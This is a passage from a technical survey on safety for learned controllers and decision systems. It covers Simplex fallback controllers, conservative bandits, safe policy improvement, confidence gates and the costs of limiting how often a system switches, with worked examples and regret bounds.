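Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, put a controller trained by reinforcement learning in charge of a delivery robot. The robot has to stay within 1 m of its planned path because the pavement is about 2 m wide. The fallback controller steers towards a point further along the path and slows down in curves. Its *region of attraction* is the set of states from which it is certain to bring the robot back to the path, and the safe region is that set without the states that break the 1 m limit. After a fallback,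 the learned controller can return only once a minimum dwell time has passed. They report that the robot stayed safe in simulation and performed about as well as established methods, and that preliminary field tests supported these results.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, gives a much better idea of how far such a proof carries over to a real robot. The decision module predicts the robot's state and checks whether at least one fallback controller could recover from there. In 4,000 simulated runs, the researchers reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. The simulation used the same equations of motion as the safety analysis. Looking one control period (0.05 s) ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.982 m from the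 path.

It was not nearly enough on the physical robot. The table totals the results for three fallback configurations on circular tracks of three curvatures, again with deliberate faults in the main controller.

| Look-ahead | Fallbacks | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

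The equations left out wheel slip and motor delays, among other things, so the real robot could leave the safe region before the fallback took effect. All three violations at the 0.50 s look-ahead happened in the configuration that can switch between two fallback controllers, even though that configuration had stayed within the limit at the same look-ahead in a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise. Seventy fallbacks without a violation are encouraging, but if they are independent, the true violation rate could still be about 4%.

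Jäger and colleagues then used a neural network trained to imitate a human driver, with a look-ahead of 0.60 s. In three runs on an urban test track, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path and needed about one fallback per run, not counting those at the start and end. Three runs is a small sample, and because they chose the look-ahead by trial and error, the mathematical guarantee doesn't cover the physical robot. They want to include wheel slip and motor delays in the safety analysis.

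### Paying for trials out of the default's earnings

Many systems have no forbidden states, but their owners cannot afford a long period of poor results. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its website without ever falling more than 10% behind what the current version would have earned. This is a *bandit problem*: at each step the learner chooses one option and sees only that option's reward. Let $\mu_0$ be the default's average reward per step and $\mu_{I_s}$ that of the option executed at step $s$. The constraint is

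$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s}\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t\qquad\text{at every step } t.$$

The left side minus the right side is the *budget*, and it must never be negative.

Suppose the default earns 1 per step, an untried option may earn 0, and $\alpha=0.1$. Each default step adds 0.1 to the budget, because it earns 1 where only 0.9 is required. A trial that earns nothing reduces the budget by 0.9. After 50 default steps the budget is 5, enough for five such trials, which use 4.5. The system has then earned 50 in 55 steps, against a required 49.5. A sixth failed trial would break the constraint unless the system first took four more default steps. At this rate, a selector that decides 26 times a year, like the portfolio system, could have two failed trials in its first year.

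Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, keeps a range of plausible values for each option's average reward. Like an ordinary bandit algorithm, it proposes the option with the highest upper end. It recalculates the budget using the lower ends for everything it has tried, and executes the proposal only if the result is not negative. An untried option has a lower end of zero, so the algorithm assumes it will earn no reward, as in the example. If later evidence raises that lower end to 0.6, each past trial of the option reduces the budget by 0.3 instead of 0.9, and the difference becomes available for further trials.

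With $K$ alternatives, $n$ steps and a slowly growing logarithmic factor $L$, an ordinary algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{nKL}$, and the constraint adds a term of order $KL/(\alpha\mu_0)$. Halving the permitted loss doubles the extra term. This term hardly grows with time, so it becomes a small part of the total regret in a long run. The obvious alternative is to run the default until the budget could cover any later loss and only then start learning, but this multiplies the whole regret by a factor of order $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid regret of order $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$ in the worst case, even if the constraint applies only to the final total reward.

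The constraint applies to average rewards, so it ignores random variation in the rewards the system actually receives. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the constraint to those actual rewards, but assumes that the default's reward is known and constant.

Using a budget means assuming that later earnings can make up for any loss. That assumption is reasonable for website revenue but not for a collision. A budget also permits long bad spells late in a run. In the example, after 10,000 default steps, it would allow 1,111 consecutive steps that earn nothing. A company that needs cash every month would have to add a monthly limit.

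### Improving a policy from recorded data

Sometimes a system cannot experiment and must learn only from records of how an existing policy performed. An ordinary learning algorithm will then often choose an action that happened to go well the two or three times it was tried. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduces a method called SPIBB to prevent this. SPIBB counts how often each action occurs in each state in the data. Where the count is below a threshold $N_\wedge$, the new policy must give the action the same probability as the old policy did. The remaining probability goes to the best of the actions that meet the threshold.

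Suppose the old policy takes actions A, B and C in some state with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The data contain 60 examples of A, 40 of B and 3 of C, with average results of 1.0, 1.4 and 5.0. An ordinary algorithm would always choose C. With a threshold of 10 examples, SPIBB leaves C at 0.2 and moves the remaining 0.8 to B. C may be the best action, in which case SPIBB misses the gain from choosing it more often.

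Laroche and colleagues prove that with probability $1-\delta$, the new policy does at most $\zeta$ worse than the old one. *More for Less* (2023) rearranges their bound to show how many examples this takes:

$$N_\wedge=\frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}.$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. One of Laroche and colleagues' tests used a simulated grid with 25 states, four actions, $\gamma=0.95$ and a total reward of at most 1. The formula requires about 33 million examples of every action in every state to guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1 with 95% probability. The full bound also subtracts the improvement predicted from the data, but even with the largest improvement possible in this grid, it still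 requires millions of examples.

The evidence that SPIBB is safe with realistic amounts of data comes from simulation, not from the theorem. In the experiments, a threshold of 20 was enough. Laroche and colleagues generated datasets for the grid 100,000 times and looked at the average result in the worst 1% of runs. Ordinary learning improved on the old policy on average but fairly often produced catastrophic policies, sometimes even from large datasets, because the old policy had hardly ever taken some actions. SPIBB avoided such policies. A variant that may take a poorly documented action less often than the old policy did, but never more often, did even better in most tests, although the safety proof does not cover it.

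SPIBB also did well in a simulated helicopter task, where a standard deep-learning method produced policies that were worse on average than the old one. SPIBB was less useful when the old policy was poor. Ordinary learning then did better and was also safer, because almost any change was an improvement.

Designers can test a new policy before adopting it, instead of restricting what it can do. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes a method in which the user chooses a minimum performance and an error probability $\delta$. The method returns a policy below that minimum with probability at most $\delta$. If no candidate passes, the old policy can stay in place. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), by the same authors, explains how to obtain a lower confidence bound on a policy's performance without running it.

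Such tests typically use *importance sampling*, which gives each recorded sequence of decisions more weight if the new policy would have been more likely to produce it. If a sequence has 20 decisions and the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of them, its weight is about a million. A handful of records can then largely determine the estimate. Laroche and colleagues cite a result that the data needed grows exponentially with sequence length. In their grid tests, these methods were nearly safe but performed well below the best policy.

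The guarantee weakens each time the test is repeated. The 2015 paper originally put the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over $k$ rounds at no more than $2\delta$. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”*, corrected this limit to $k\delta$. With $\delta=5\%$, the limit is 50% after ten rounds rather than 10%, and after twenty rounds it is 100%, which guarantees nothing. To keep the total at or below 5% over ten rounds, designers can set $\delta$ to 0.5% for each. Thomas notes that the true risk may be lower than the corrected limit.

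### Three premises behind the guarantees

Simplex, conservative bandits and safe policy improvement all rely on three assumptions, any of which can fail: designers know how the default performs, the system can return to the default from its current state, and the default stays safe for as long as it runs.

*The default's performance is known.* Suppose a company believes its default earns 0.8 per step when it now earns 1. An alternative that earns 0.85 looks like an improvement, so the learner may settle on it and end up 15% behind the default, although $\alpha$ allows a loss of only 10%. The delivery robot had the same problem, because its fallback took longer to recover than the equations predicted.

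This premise is the easiest to relax. Conservative UCB can learn the default's reward as it runs, with only slightly more regret, and *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) has a similar extension for settings where the best choice depends on context. SPIBB requires knowledge only of what the old policy does, not how well it performs, and *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves bounds for when even that must be estimated from data. But SPIBB's guarantee is relative to the old policy, so if that policy was harmful, the new one may be about as harmful.

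*The system can return to the default.* In a bandit problem, the system can choose the default at any time and earn its full value. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that this is not true when actions change the state, because choosing the default may not start rebuilding the budget right away. Suppose a shop earns 1 a day under its usual ordering policy, and a failed trial empties its shelves for ten more days. The trial costs eleven days' earnings instead of one, and with $\alpha=0.1$ the shop needs 99 normal days instead of nine to make up the loss.

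*The default stays safe for as long as the system uses it.* This fails when the default is to repeat the last command and the system's surroundings change.

### When holding the last command goes stale

Ahmari, Hemmati and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Vision-Only Heading Alignment for UAV–UGV Cooperative Systems*, studied a drone that has to match the heading of a ground vehicle it sees through a camera. A model that they left unchanged predicts the heading from the position, size and shape of the vehicle in the image. Their gate executes the prediction only if the vehicle appears large enough and the last few predictions agree closely. Otherwise the system either repeats its previous command or makes a *bounded update*, which moves the command part of the way towards the new prediction:

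$$u_t=(1-\lambda)\,u_{t-1}+\lambda\,\hat\theta_t.$$

Here $u_t$ is the command, $\hat\theta_t$ is the rejected prediction and $\lambda$ is a fraction that may change after a long series of rejections. The researchers set the gate's thresholds on one part of a laboratory recording and tested on another, adding artificial noise to the vehicle's position or size in the image. The table gives the commands' average error in degrees.

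| Test data | Predictions executed by gate | No gate | Gate, last command held | Gate, bounded update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 96.4% | 0.094 | 0.102 | 0.100 |
| Strongest position noise | 1.6% | 0.748 | 3.215 | 0.496 |
| Strongest size noise | 54.0% | 0.228 | 0.350 | 0.248 |

Under strong position noise, the few predictions that the gate accepted had an average error of only 0.44 degrees. But it accepted fewer than 2 in 100, and between accepted predictions the drone's command stayed fixed while the vehicle turned. The resulting error was more than four times as large as with no gate. The commands were also extremely smooth, so this system would have ranked best on a test that measured only smoothness and the accuracy of accepted predictions.

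The bounded update fixed most of this without changing any of the gate's decisions. Suppose the correct heading turns by 1 degree per step and $\lambda$ is 0.2. After 30 rejections, a held command is 30 degrees off, while a bounded update lags by about 4 degrees if the predictions are right on average. If the predictions are consistently wrong, however, the command takes on 89% of their error after ten steps, so the bounded update removes some of the gate's protection.

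The system with no gate had the lowest error in two of the three conditions. The gate with bounded updates had the lowest error only under strong position noise, where nearly all its commands came from the update rather than accepted predictions. Blending each prediction with the previous command averages out noise, so a system with no gate might have done as well if it did this at every step. Ahmari and colleagues did not test this. They also used a recording, in which a bad command cannot turn the drone away and spoil the next image, so errors in flight could be larger.

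### Systems that can stop and systems that must keep operating

A default can be simple if the system can stop safely. A stop-safe system can reach a state of rest and stay there without further control, like the cart standing in front of the wall. Its default only has to bring it to that state. A system that must keep operating has no such state, so its default has to be a working controller.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that the safe controller in a Simplex system typically either simply halts the system or uses classical control methods. They tested the architecture on a wheeled rover and on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a motor balances upright on a rotating arm. A rover can usually stop, and its safety monitor can enforce limits on speed and on the distance to obstacles. Cutting the pendulum's motor lets the pole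 fall, which is the failure the system is supposed to prevent. The monitor therefore has to hand over control while the classical controller can still balance the pole.

The fallback must also keep working through any fault that disables the learned controller. Nesti and colleagues run the neural network in one virtual machine and the sensing, monitoring and fallback in another, on the same chip but strictly isolated. The fallback can then take over when the network's command is dangerous or arrives too late. They report that it prevented faults from the learned component in both systems.

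Some systems can stop safely only in certain places or for a limited time. A car can stop safely in a parking bay, but in a live traffic lane it becomes an obstacle, and stopping has caused harm in real road incidents. A drone with ten minutes of battery left that is six minutes from its landing site can hover safely for at most four minutes, after which it can no longer reach the site. The decision module's recoverable set has to account for remaining battery, so that the drone leaves in time even if nothing else has gone wrong.

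The portfolio system also has to keep operating, since it stays exposed to the market even when it makes no trades. Nobody has shown that there is a set of market conditions in which its default objective keeps losses within a fixed limit. The default may still be a sensible choice, but it does not offer the kind of guarantee that a Simplex fallback does.

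## What limiting switches costs

### How a gate can add switches

Suppose a selector proposes the same non-default option, A, at ten consecutive decision times while its confidence alternates between 0.25 and 0.15. Without a gate, the system would execute A every time. A gate with a threshold of 0.2 accepts A at the odd times and substitutes the default, D, at the even times, which causes nine switches in ten decisions. Engineers call this rapid switching *chattering*.

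The table shows what happens when designers add a switching limit to the gate.

| Rule | Executed options | Changes | Decisions on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | A A A A A A A A A A | 0 | 10 |
| Gate at 0.2 | A D A D A D A D A D | 9 | 5 |
| Hysteresis: 0.2 to adopt A, 0.1 to keep it | A A A A A A A A A A | 0 | 10 |
| Persistence: fall back after two low scores in a row | A A A A A A A A A A | 0 | 10 |
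| Dwell time: no change in the two decisions after a change | A D D D A A A D D D | 3 | 4 |
| Charge of 0.1 per change | A A A A A A A A A A | 0 | 10 |
| Cap: three changes in the whole run | A D A D D D D D D D | 3 | 2 |
| Cap that forces the default: two changes in any three decisions | A D A D D D A D D D | 5 | 3 |

Hysteresis works here because a score of 0.15 is too low for the system to adopt A but high enough for it to keep A. Any gap between the two thresholds that is wider than the fluctuation, which spans 0.10, would stop the chattering, but the system may settle on either option. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.1, it keeps whichever option it starts with, A or D. The switch rate is zero in both cases, but a system that stays on D misses whatever A would have gained.

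The persistence rule ignores isolated low scores. If confidence fell permanently, the system would execute one more low-confidence proposal before falling back, or four more if the rule waited for five low scores. The minimum dwell time spaces out changes whether or not they are justified. It keeps the system on D at time 3, when confidence is high, and on A at time 6, when confidence is low.

A charge per switch requires a value for each decision. Suppose A is worth 0.05 more than D when confidence is high and 0.05 less when it is low. If the charge is 0.1, switching to D for one decision adds more in charges than it gains, so the system stays on A. If the charge is 0.02, switching to D and back adds 0.04 in charges and gains 0.05, so the chattering continues. The charge stops only the changes that aren't worth making, provided the assumed values are right.

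The hard cap is the crudest rule in the table, because the system has to keep whichever option is running when its allowance runs out. Here it uses up its three changes by time 4 and stays on D for the rest of the run. With a cap of two, it would have stayed on A from time 3, raising the number of decisions on A from two to nine.

Sakurai and colleagues expect the gate in the portfolio system to reduce instability by blocking low-confidence changes. They report a switch rate of 46% with the gate but don't report the rate without it, so their figures don't show whether the gate removed more changes than it added.

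### Caps that force the default

The last row of the table applies the portfolio system's cap, which executes the default after too many recent changes. At time 4 the gate has already chosen D, the default, so the cap allows a third change. At times 5 and 9 the gate accepts A, but the cap keeps the system on D. When the default has only one alternative, the cap can block a switch back to that alternative but can't block a switch to the default.

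With three or more options, a cap that forces the default can itself cause a switch, as when the cap in the earlier portfolio example moved the system from return-seeking to the default. A cap that keeps the current option never allows more switches than its maximum, but it can hold the system on a risky option that both the selector and the gate have rejected. Keeping the current option makes sense if switching itself does the harm. Forcing the default makes more sense if frequent switches suggest that the selector has become unreliable.

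The portfolio system includes the decision still being made when it counts changes, which prevents a worse fault. Suppose a cap counted only completed changes and forced a return to the default, D, once there had been two in the last three decisions. If the system had moved from D to B to A and its selector now proposed staying on A, the cap would force it back to D, a third change that no part of the system had proposed. This can't happen under Sakurai and colleagues' rule, because a system running a non-default option was within the maximum at the last count, and staying adds nothing to that count. However, the optional language-model auditor acts after the count, so its override can still add a change that was not checked against the cap.

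### Smoothing and blending

Designers can also steady the signal that triggers the changes. Li, in *RSCA*, tested this in simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. The system moves from a fast learned policy to a slower planner when the models in an ensemble disagree. A number $s_t$ between 0 and 1 rises with the disagreement, and the gate uses a running average of it:

$$\alpha_t=\beta\,\alpha_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,s_t.$$

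The planner is dominant when $\alpha_t$ is at least 0.5. This is smoothing with a single threshold, although Li calls it hysteresis. With strong noise in the gate's input, the system changed mode 25.1 times per episode without smoothing ($\beta=0$) and 1.0 times with $\beta=0.9$. In a separate test without noise, gravity rose from 9.8 to 15 m/s². At the highest gravity, the smoothed system failed in 20% of episodes, while the unsmoothed one never failed.

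The delay helps explain those failures. If $s_t$ jumps from 0 to 1, a gate with $\beta=0.9$ takes seven steps to respond, because $1-0.9^n$ first exceeds 0.5 at $n=7$, and a pole can fall in that time. The size of the effect is uncertain, since Li elsewhere puts the additional failure rate at about 3% and used only ten random seeds. The noise test added noise only to the gate's input, while the control actions used the true state. It therefore shows that smoothing reduces chattering, but it does not measure how much harm chattering would do on a machine with noisy sensors.

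Smoothing can also postpone chattering without ending it. In the ten-decision example, an average with $\beta=0.9$ that starts at 0.25 stays above the threshold of 0.2 for all ten decisions. If the signal kept alternating, the average would settle into a cycle between 0.197 and 0.203, and from about the 30th decision the system would again switch options at every decision. Combining smoothing with hysteresis prevents this, and the two thresholds can then be closer together because the smoothed signal fluctuates less.

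The size of a change can matter as much as the number of changes. In *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019) cite a pacemaker study in which a change of controller caused a jump from 65 to 120 beats per minute, which could make patients dizzy. They replace abrupt switching with a weighted average of the two controllers' outputs and use a reinforcement-learning algorithm to adjust the weights. With this method, their small test car left the track 60% less often than under the learned controller alone.

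They recommend blending only for systems that can tolerate occasional violations of their limits. An average of two safe actions may be unsafe. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, averaging their commands leads straight into it. Blending also requires outputs that can be averaged, so it doesn't work for choices such as which of two treatments to give.

### Slow switching and stability

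Frequent switching can make a machine unstable even if every controller is stable on its own. A stable controller eventually brings the machine back to its target, but the deviation may grow before it shrinks. If every switch comes while the deviation is growing, the growth compounds. Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that a linear system with individually stable controllers remains stable if switching is slow enough on average.

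The proof gives each controller $p$ its own measure $V_p$ of how far the machine is from its target. While controller $p$ runs, $V_p$ shrinks at a rate of at least $2\lambda_0$. When controller $q$ takes over, $V_q$ replaces $V_p$ and may be larger by a factor of at most $\mu$. After $N$ changes in a time $t$, the measure is therefore at most

$$\mu^{N}e^{-2\lambda_0 t}$$

times its starting value. It shrinks in the long run if the average time between changes is longer than $\ln\mu/(2\lambda_0)$.

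Suppose the measure halves every second and each change can at most quadruple it. With a change every three seconds, the measure shrinks by a factor of eight between changes and then grows by at most a factor of four, so it at least halves in each cycle. With a change every second, the upper limit on the measure doubles in each cycle, so the machine may be stable but the limit doesn't guarantee it. The limit stays constant when changes are two seconds apart.

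Hespanha and Morse don't require every interval to be that long. They allow at most

$$N_0+\frac{t}{\tau_D}$$

changes in any period of length $t$, where $\tau_D$ is the *average dwell time* and $N_0$, the *chatter bound*, allows for short bursts. With $N_0=3$ and $\tau_D=2.5$ seconds, the system may change controller up to seven times in ten seconds, and some of those changes may follow each other closely. Stability holds for any chatter bound, but a burst can do harm before its effect dies away. In the example, three quick changes could multiply the measure by 64.

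A fixed minimum dwell time is simpler but can be dangerous in nonlinear systems. If the wrong controller is active, the deviation can grow without limit before the dwell time ends. Hespanha and Morse note that designers of adaptive controllers for such systems have therefore mostly used hysteresis, which allows an immediate switch if the evidence is strong enough.

They also worked out how slowly such a rule switches. A supervisor keeps a running measure of how badly each controller's model of the machine predicts its behaviour, and changes controller when the current one's measure is at least $1+h$ times the lowest. With $m$ controllers and a rate $\lambda$ that sets how fast old errors fade, the average dwell time is at least

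$$\tau_D=\frac{\ln(1+h)}{2\lambda m}.$$

With two controllers and $\lambda=0.1$ per second, guaranteeing an average of two seconds between switches requires $1+h$ to be about 2.2, so the supervisor keeps a controller until its error measure is more than twice the lowest available. With four controllers, the factor rises to about 5. Designers can also make old errors fade more slowly, but the supervisor then takes longer to detect a real change.

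The theorem assumes that every controller is stable, so it does not cover a learned controller that nobody has proved stable, such as the one in a Simplex architecture. It shows only that switching between controllers does not make the machine unstable, not that the system chooses the best one.

### A few switches are enough if nothing changes

For choices such as prices or website designs, stability is rarely the concern, and theorists measure the cost of a switching limit by regret. Simchi-Levi and Xu (2019), in *Phase Transitions in Bandits with Switching Constraints*, study a bandit problem with $K$ options and $T$ steps, in which the learner may switch at most $S$ times. Each option has a fixed but unknown average reward. For a fixed number of options, the lowest regret that a learner can guarantee grows as

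$$T^{\,1/(2-2^{-q})},\qquad q=\left\lfloor\frac{S-1}{K-1}\right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. With two options and 10,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is about 10,000 for one switch, 464 for two, 193 for three and 136 for four. With unlimited switches it is about 100.

One switch is almost useless because the learner cannot go back. If it tries A and then B, and B turns out worse, it has to stay with B. With two switches, it can try each option for $n$ steps and then choose the one that did better. The learner can lose up to about $n$ during the trial. It can still choose the worse option if the two averages differ by only about $1/\sqrt n$, and could then lose up to $T/\sqrt n$ over the rest of the run. The two losses are equal when $n=T^{2/3}$, which is about 464 steps for $T=10{,}000$.

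A third switch allows the learner to split the trial into two stages. A first stage of about 193 steps per option is enough to rule out one option if the difference between them is large. Otherwise, the learner runs a second stage of about 2,700 steps per option, in which the wrong choice loses little per step because the options are close. The learner can start the second stage with the option it tried last, which saves a switch.

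With more options, the regret falls in jumps as the limit rises. With five options, any limit below five switches leaves the regret proportional to $T$, since trying all of them takes four switches and returning to the best may take a fifth. Limits of five to eight all give an exponent of $2/3$, and the exponent next improves at nine. Raising the limit from five to eight therefore improves little beyond the constant.

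Coming close to unrestricted performance takes on the order of $K\log\log T$ switches. The double logarithm (to base 2) is about 3.7 for 10,000 and 4.3 for a million, so a run 100 times longer needs hardly any more switches. Results are similar for *batched* learning, in which the learner may update its policy only a few times. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) finds a doubly logarithmic threshold for problems in which the best option depends on context. Above that threshold, the restriction carries no further statistical penalty.

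*Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to tasks in which actions change the state. For episodes of $H$ steps, about $H+\log_2\log_2 n$ policies are enough for near-optimal regret over $n$ episodes. The learner fixes its update times before it starts, which would suit a clinical trial that treats patients in groups.

A charge per switch also matters little in the long run if each option's average reward stays fixed. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) confirms that, in this case, the lowest achievable regret in the limit does not depend on the size of the charge. The learner can test an option many times in a row before switching.

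### When rewards can change arbitrarily

These results depend on old observations remaining valid. *Adversarial* bounds drop that assumption and cover any sequence of rewards, including one that an opponent designed to mislead the learner. Altschuler and Talwar (2018), in *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching*, found the rates for a hard switching limit. With $n$ options, the lowest guaranteed regret is of order

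$$\frac{T\sqrt n}{\sqrt S}$$

if the learner sees only the result of the option it executes. If it sees the results of all options, the regret is of order $T\log n/S$ up to about $\sqrt{T\log n}$ switches, and further switches bring no improvement.

The table compares these rates for two options and 10,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Switches allowed | Fixed averages | Arbitrary rewards, only executed option seen | Arbitrary rewards, all options seen |
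|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 464 | 7,071 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 193 | 5,774 | 3,333 |
| 4 | 136 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Four switches are nearly enough when averages are fixed, but they leave regret in the thousands when rewards can change arbitrarily. A simple strategy explains the middle column. The learner divides the run into $S$ blocks and keeps one option throughout each. This leaves only $S$ decisions, for which unrestricted regret is about $\sqrt S$, but each decision matters $T/S$ times as much, so the total regret is about $T/\sqrt S$. Seeing every option's result, as the portfolio system does, helps because the learner no longer has to switch to an option to learn about it.

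*Near-Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Switching Costs* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) shows the same contrast for reinforcement learning. If rewards follow a fixed distribution, a number of policy changes that grows as $\log\log T$ is enough to keep regret to about $\sqrt T$ over $T$ episodes. If rewards can change arbitrarily, the same number of changes leaves regret nearly proportional to $T$, and reaching about $\sqrt T$ requires a policy change in almost every episode. Methods for the fixed case switch less and less often, on the assumption that what was learned early stays true. Shi and colleagues instead space the changes evenly, about every $T^{1/3}$ episodes, which is roughly every 22 episodes in a run of 10,000.

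Their spacing suits a charge per switch, which Altschuler and Talwar distinguish from a hard cap on the number of switches with no charge for each one. With a charge of 1, the learner chooses the number of switches, $S$, to balance $T/\sqrt S$ against $S$, which gives $S=T^{2/3}$ and a total of the same order. Gan (2026) proves in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* that the exact rate for a fixed number of options is $(T/\log T)^{2/3}$.

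Keeping one option throughout each block is therefore slightly wasteful. Gan's algorithm switches up to four times per block, at random moments, and gives more weight to results from just before and after a switch. Those results come from nearly the same conditions, so comparing them cancels much of the change that affects all options alike. For 10,000 steps the logarithmic factor is about 4, but the theorem does not specify the constants, so the practical gain could be smaller.

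An algorithm designed for a setting that penalizes each switch may not work when the number of switches is capped. Altschuler and Talwar point out that several standard methods limit the number of switches only on average. A method that averages 100 switches may need many more in an unlucky run, and a hard cap of 100 would then prevent it from switching again. They developed methods that stay within a limit with high probability when the learner can see every option's result. Their guarantees assume that the rewards do not react to the learner's choices. If an opponent can see and respond to those choices, for example by exploiting a trading system that can't change its position, any algorithm with a tight switching limit can suffer regret proportional to $T$.

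Sometimes designers cannot choose when changes are possible, because a committee meets once a quarter or a device accepts updates only during maintenance. *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (2026) studies the case where the environment sets the update times. For options with fixed reward distributions, it derives a measure of how much a given timetable multiplies regret compared with updating at any time.

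### Low regret can hide many wrong choices

All these bounds, including the adversarial ones, compare the learner with the best single option in hindsight, which is a weak standard if the best option keeps changing.

Suppose option A is best in the odd periods of a 12-period run and option B is best in the even periods. A system that may switch three times divides the run into at most four stretches and uses one option in each. That option is right in every other period, so it is right in at most half the periods in its stretch, rounded up. Rounding adds at most half a period per stretch, so the system is right in at most $6+4\times\tfrac12=8$ periods and wrong in at least four, even if it knows the whole sequence in advance. It can reach this limit by choosing A, B and A in the first three periods and B in the other nine.

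A system that never switches is right in six periods and has zero regret, since no single option does better. The system with three switches has a regret of minus two, although it is wrong a third of the time. *Non-stationary Bandit Convex Optimization* (2025) uses two stricter standards. *Dynamic regret* compares the system with the best option at every step, which gives the three-switch system a regret of four periods. *Switching regret* compares it with the best sequence that changes no more than a given number of times. With a limit of three changes, its regret is zero, because the remaining loss comes from the cap on switches and not from the selector.

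Once the system has switched once, correcting each further wrong period takes two more switches. This affects whether to cap the number of switches or apply a penalty to each one. If a right period scores 1, a wrong one scores 0 and the penalty per switch is below 0.5, the best plan is to switch all 11 times. Between 0.5 and 1, it is best to switch once, and above 1, never. With a constant penalty, stopping after three switches is never better than the best of these plans. A cap of three makes sense only if the harm rises steeply after the third switch, for example because a machine part wears out or users lose trust.

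Without foresight, a quick reaction can be worse than none. A system that executes whatever was best in the previous period is wrong in at least 11 of the 12 periods. A persistence rule that waits until an option has been best for two periods in a row never reacts and is wrong in only six. If each period lasts ten steps, a rule that reacts after three steps is wrong for 33 of the 120 steps, three after each of the 11 changes. A rule that waits seven steps is wrong for 77, while a system that never switches is wrong for 60. To do better than never switching, a rule has to wait less than about half the time for which an option stays best.

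### How large a budget a changing world requires

Patel (2026), in *When Is Tracking Affordable?*, a preprint, turns the 12-period pattern into a general result. The learner chooses a position on a line of length $D$, and the best position alternates between the two ends. Instead of counting switches, Patel limits the total distance $S$ that the learner may move. Let $P$ be the total distance that the best position moves and $G$ the loss per unit of distance from it. In the worst case, dynamic regret over $T$ steps is at least

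$$c_0\,GDT\left(1-c_1\frac{S}{P}\right)$$

for some constants $c_0$ and $c_1$. If the budget is a small enough fraction of $P$, the regret is proportional to $T$, however long the run. The learner in the proof knows the whole sequence beforehand, so better predictions would not help.

In Patel's simulations, a nearly optimal plan had a regret of about $\tfrac12(1-S/P)$ times the maximum. In the 12-period example, the best option changes 11 times ($P$) and the system may switch three times ($S$), so the formula gives 36%, or about 4.4 periods. The exact regret is four periods, which differs from the estimate because the formula describes long runs and the learner can also stop between the two ends.

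The problem can arise even if the best position rarely changes. In another simulation, Patel set $P$ to $\sqrt T$, so changes were rarer in longer runs. An unrestricted learner's regret fell from 6.0% of the maximum in a run of 250 steps to 1.1% in a run of 8,000. A learner with a budget of $P/4$ stayed at about 50%, the same as if it had never moved, although the formula for a nearly optimal plan gives 37.5% at that budget. A slow-moving learner may reach one end just as the best position returns to the other.

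A cap on switching may lose little even when the best option changes often. Patel notes that when the best position wanders within a small region, it can cover a long distance while a learner that stands still loses little. For a choice among separate options, the equivalent is a series of near ties. Some of the frequent changes of the best objective in the portfolio data may have been near ties. Designers should therefore estimate the loss from a cap by adding up the losses from staying put rather than counting how often the best option changed. With recorded results for every option, they can calculate the best possible sequence for each cap and how much it loses.

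Patel also shows that a standard learning algorithm can keep average dynamic regret close to zero if the budget is much larger than $D+P$. How fast regret can fall between the two regimes is an open question. In tests on five real daily series, including the S&P 500 index and New York temperatures, regret stayed high when the budget was far below $P$ and dropped as the budget approached $P$. But designers only know $P$ afterwards, so when they set the limit they have to guess how much the world will change.

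A tight cap on switches also makes change harder to notice. If a system sees only the results of the option it executes, it has to retry an abandoned option to learn whether that option has improved, and each trial usually takes two switches, one there and one back. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) examines one hidden improvement and finds that limiting a learner's regret more tightly while nothing changes puts it at risk of more regret after a change. A change detector does not remove this trade-off, because it needs data from the option the learner has stopped using.

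A cap on switches over the whole run makes this worse, because a system that has used its last switch cannot test an old option or return to it. A limit that renews over time, such as an average dwell time with a small allowance for bursts, keeps some switches available for later trials.

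## Experiments on recorded data and in simulation

Experiments on recorded data can show whether a real selector meets the conditions of these theorems. The portfolio system is a good first test because its data include the result of every objective at every decision time.

### The portfolio system's threshold

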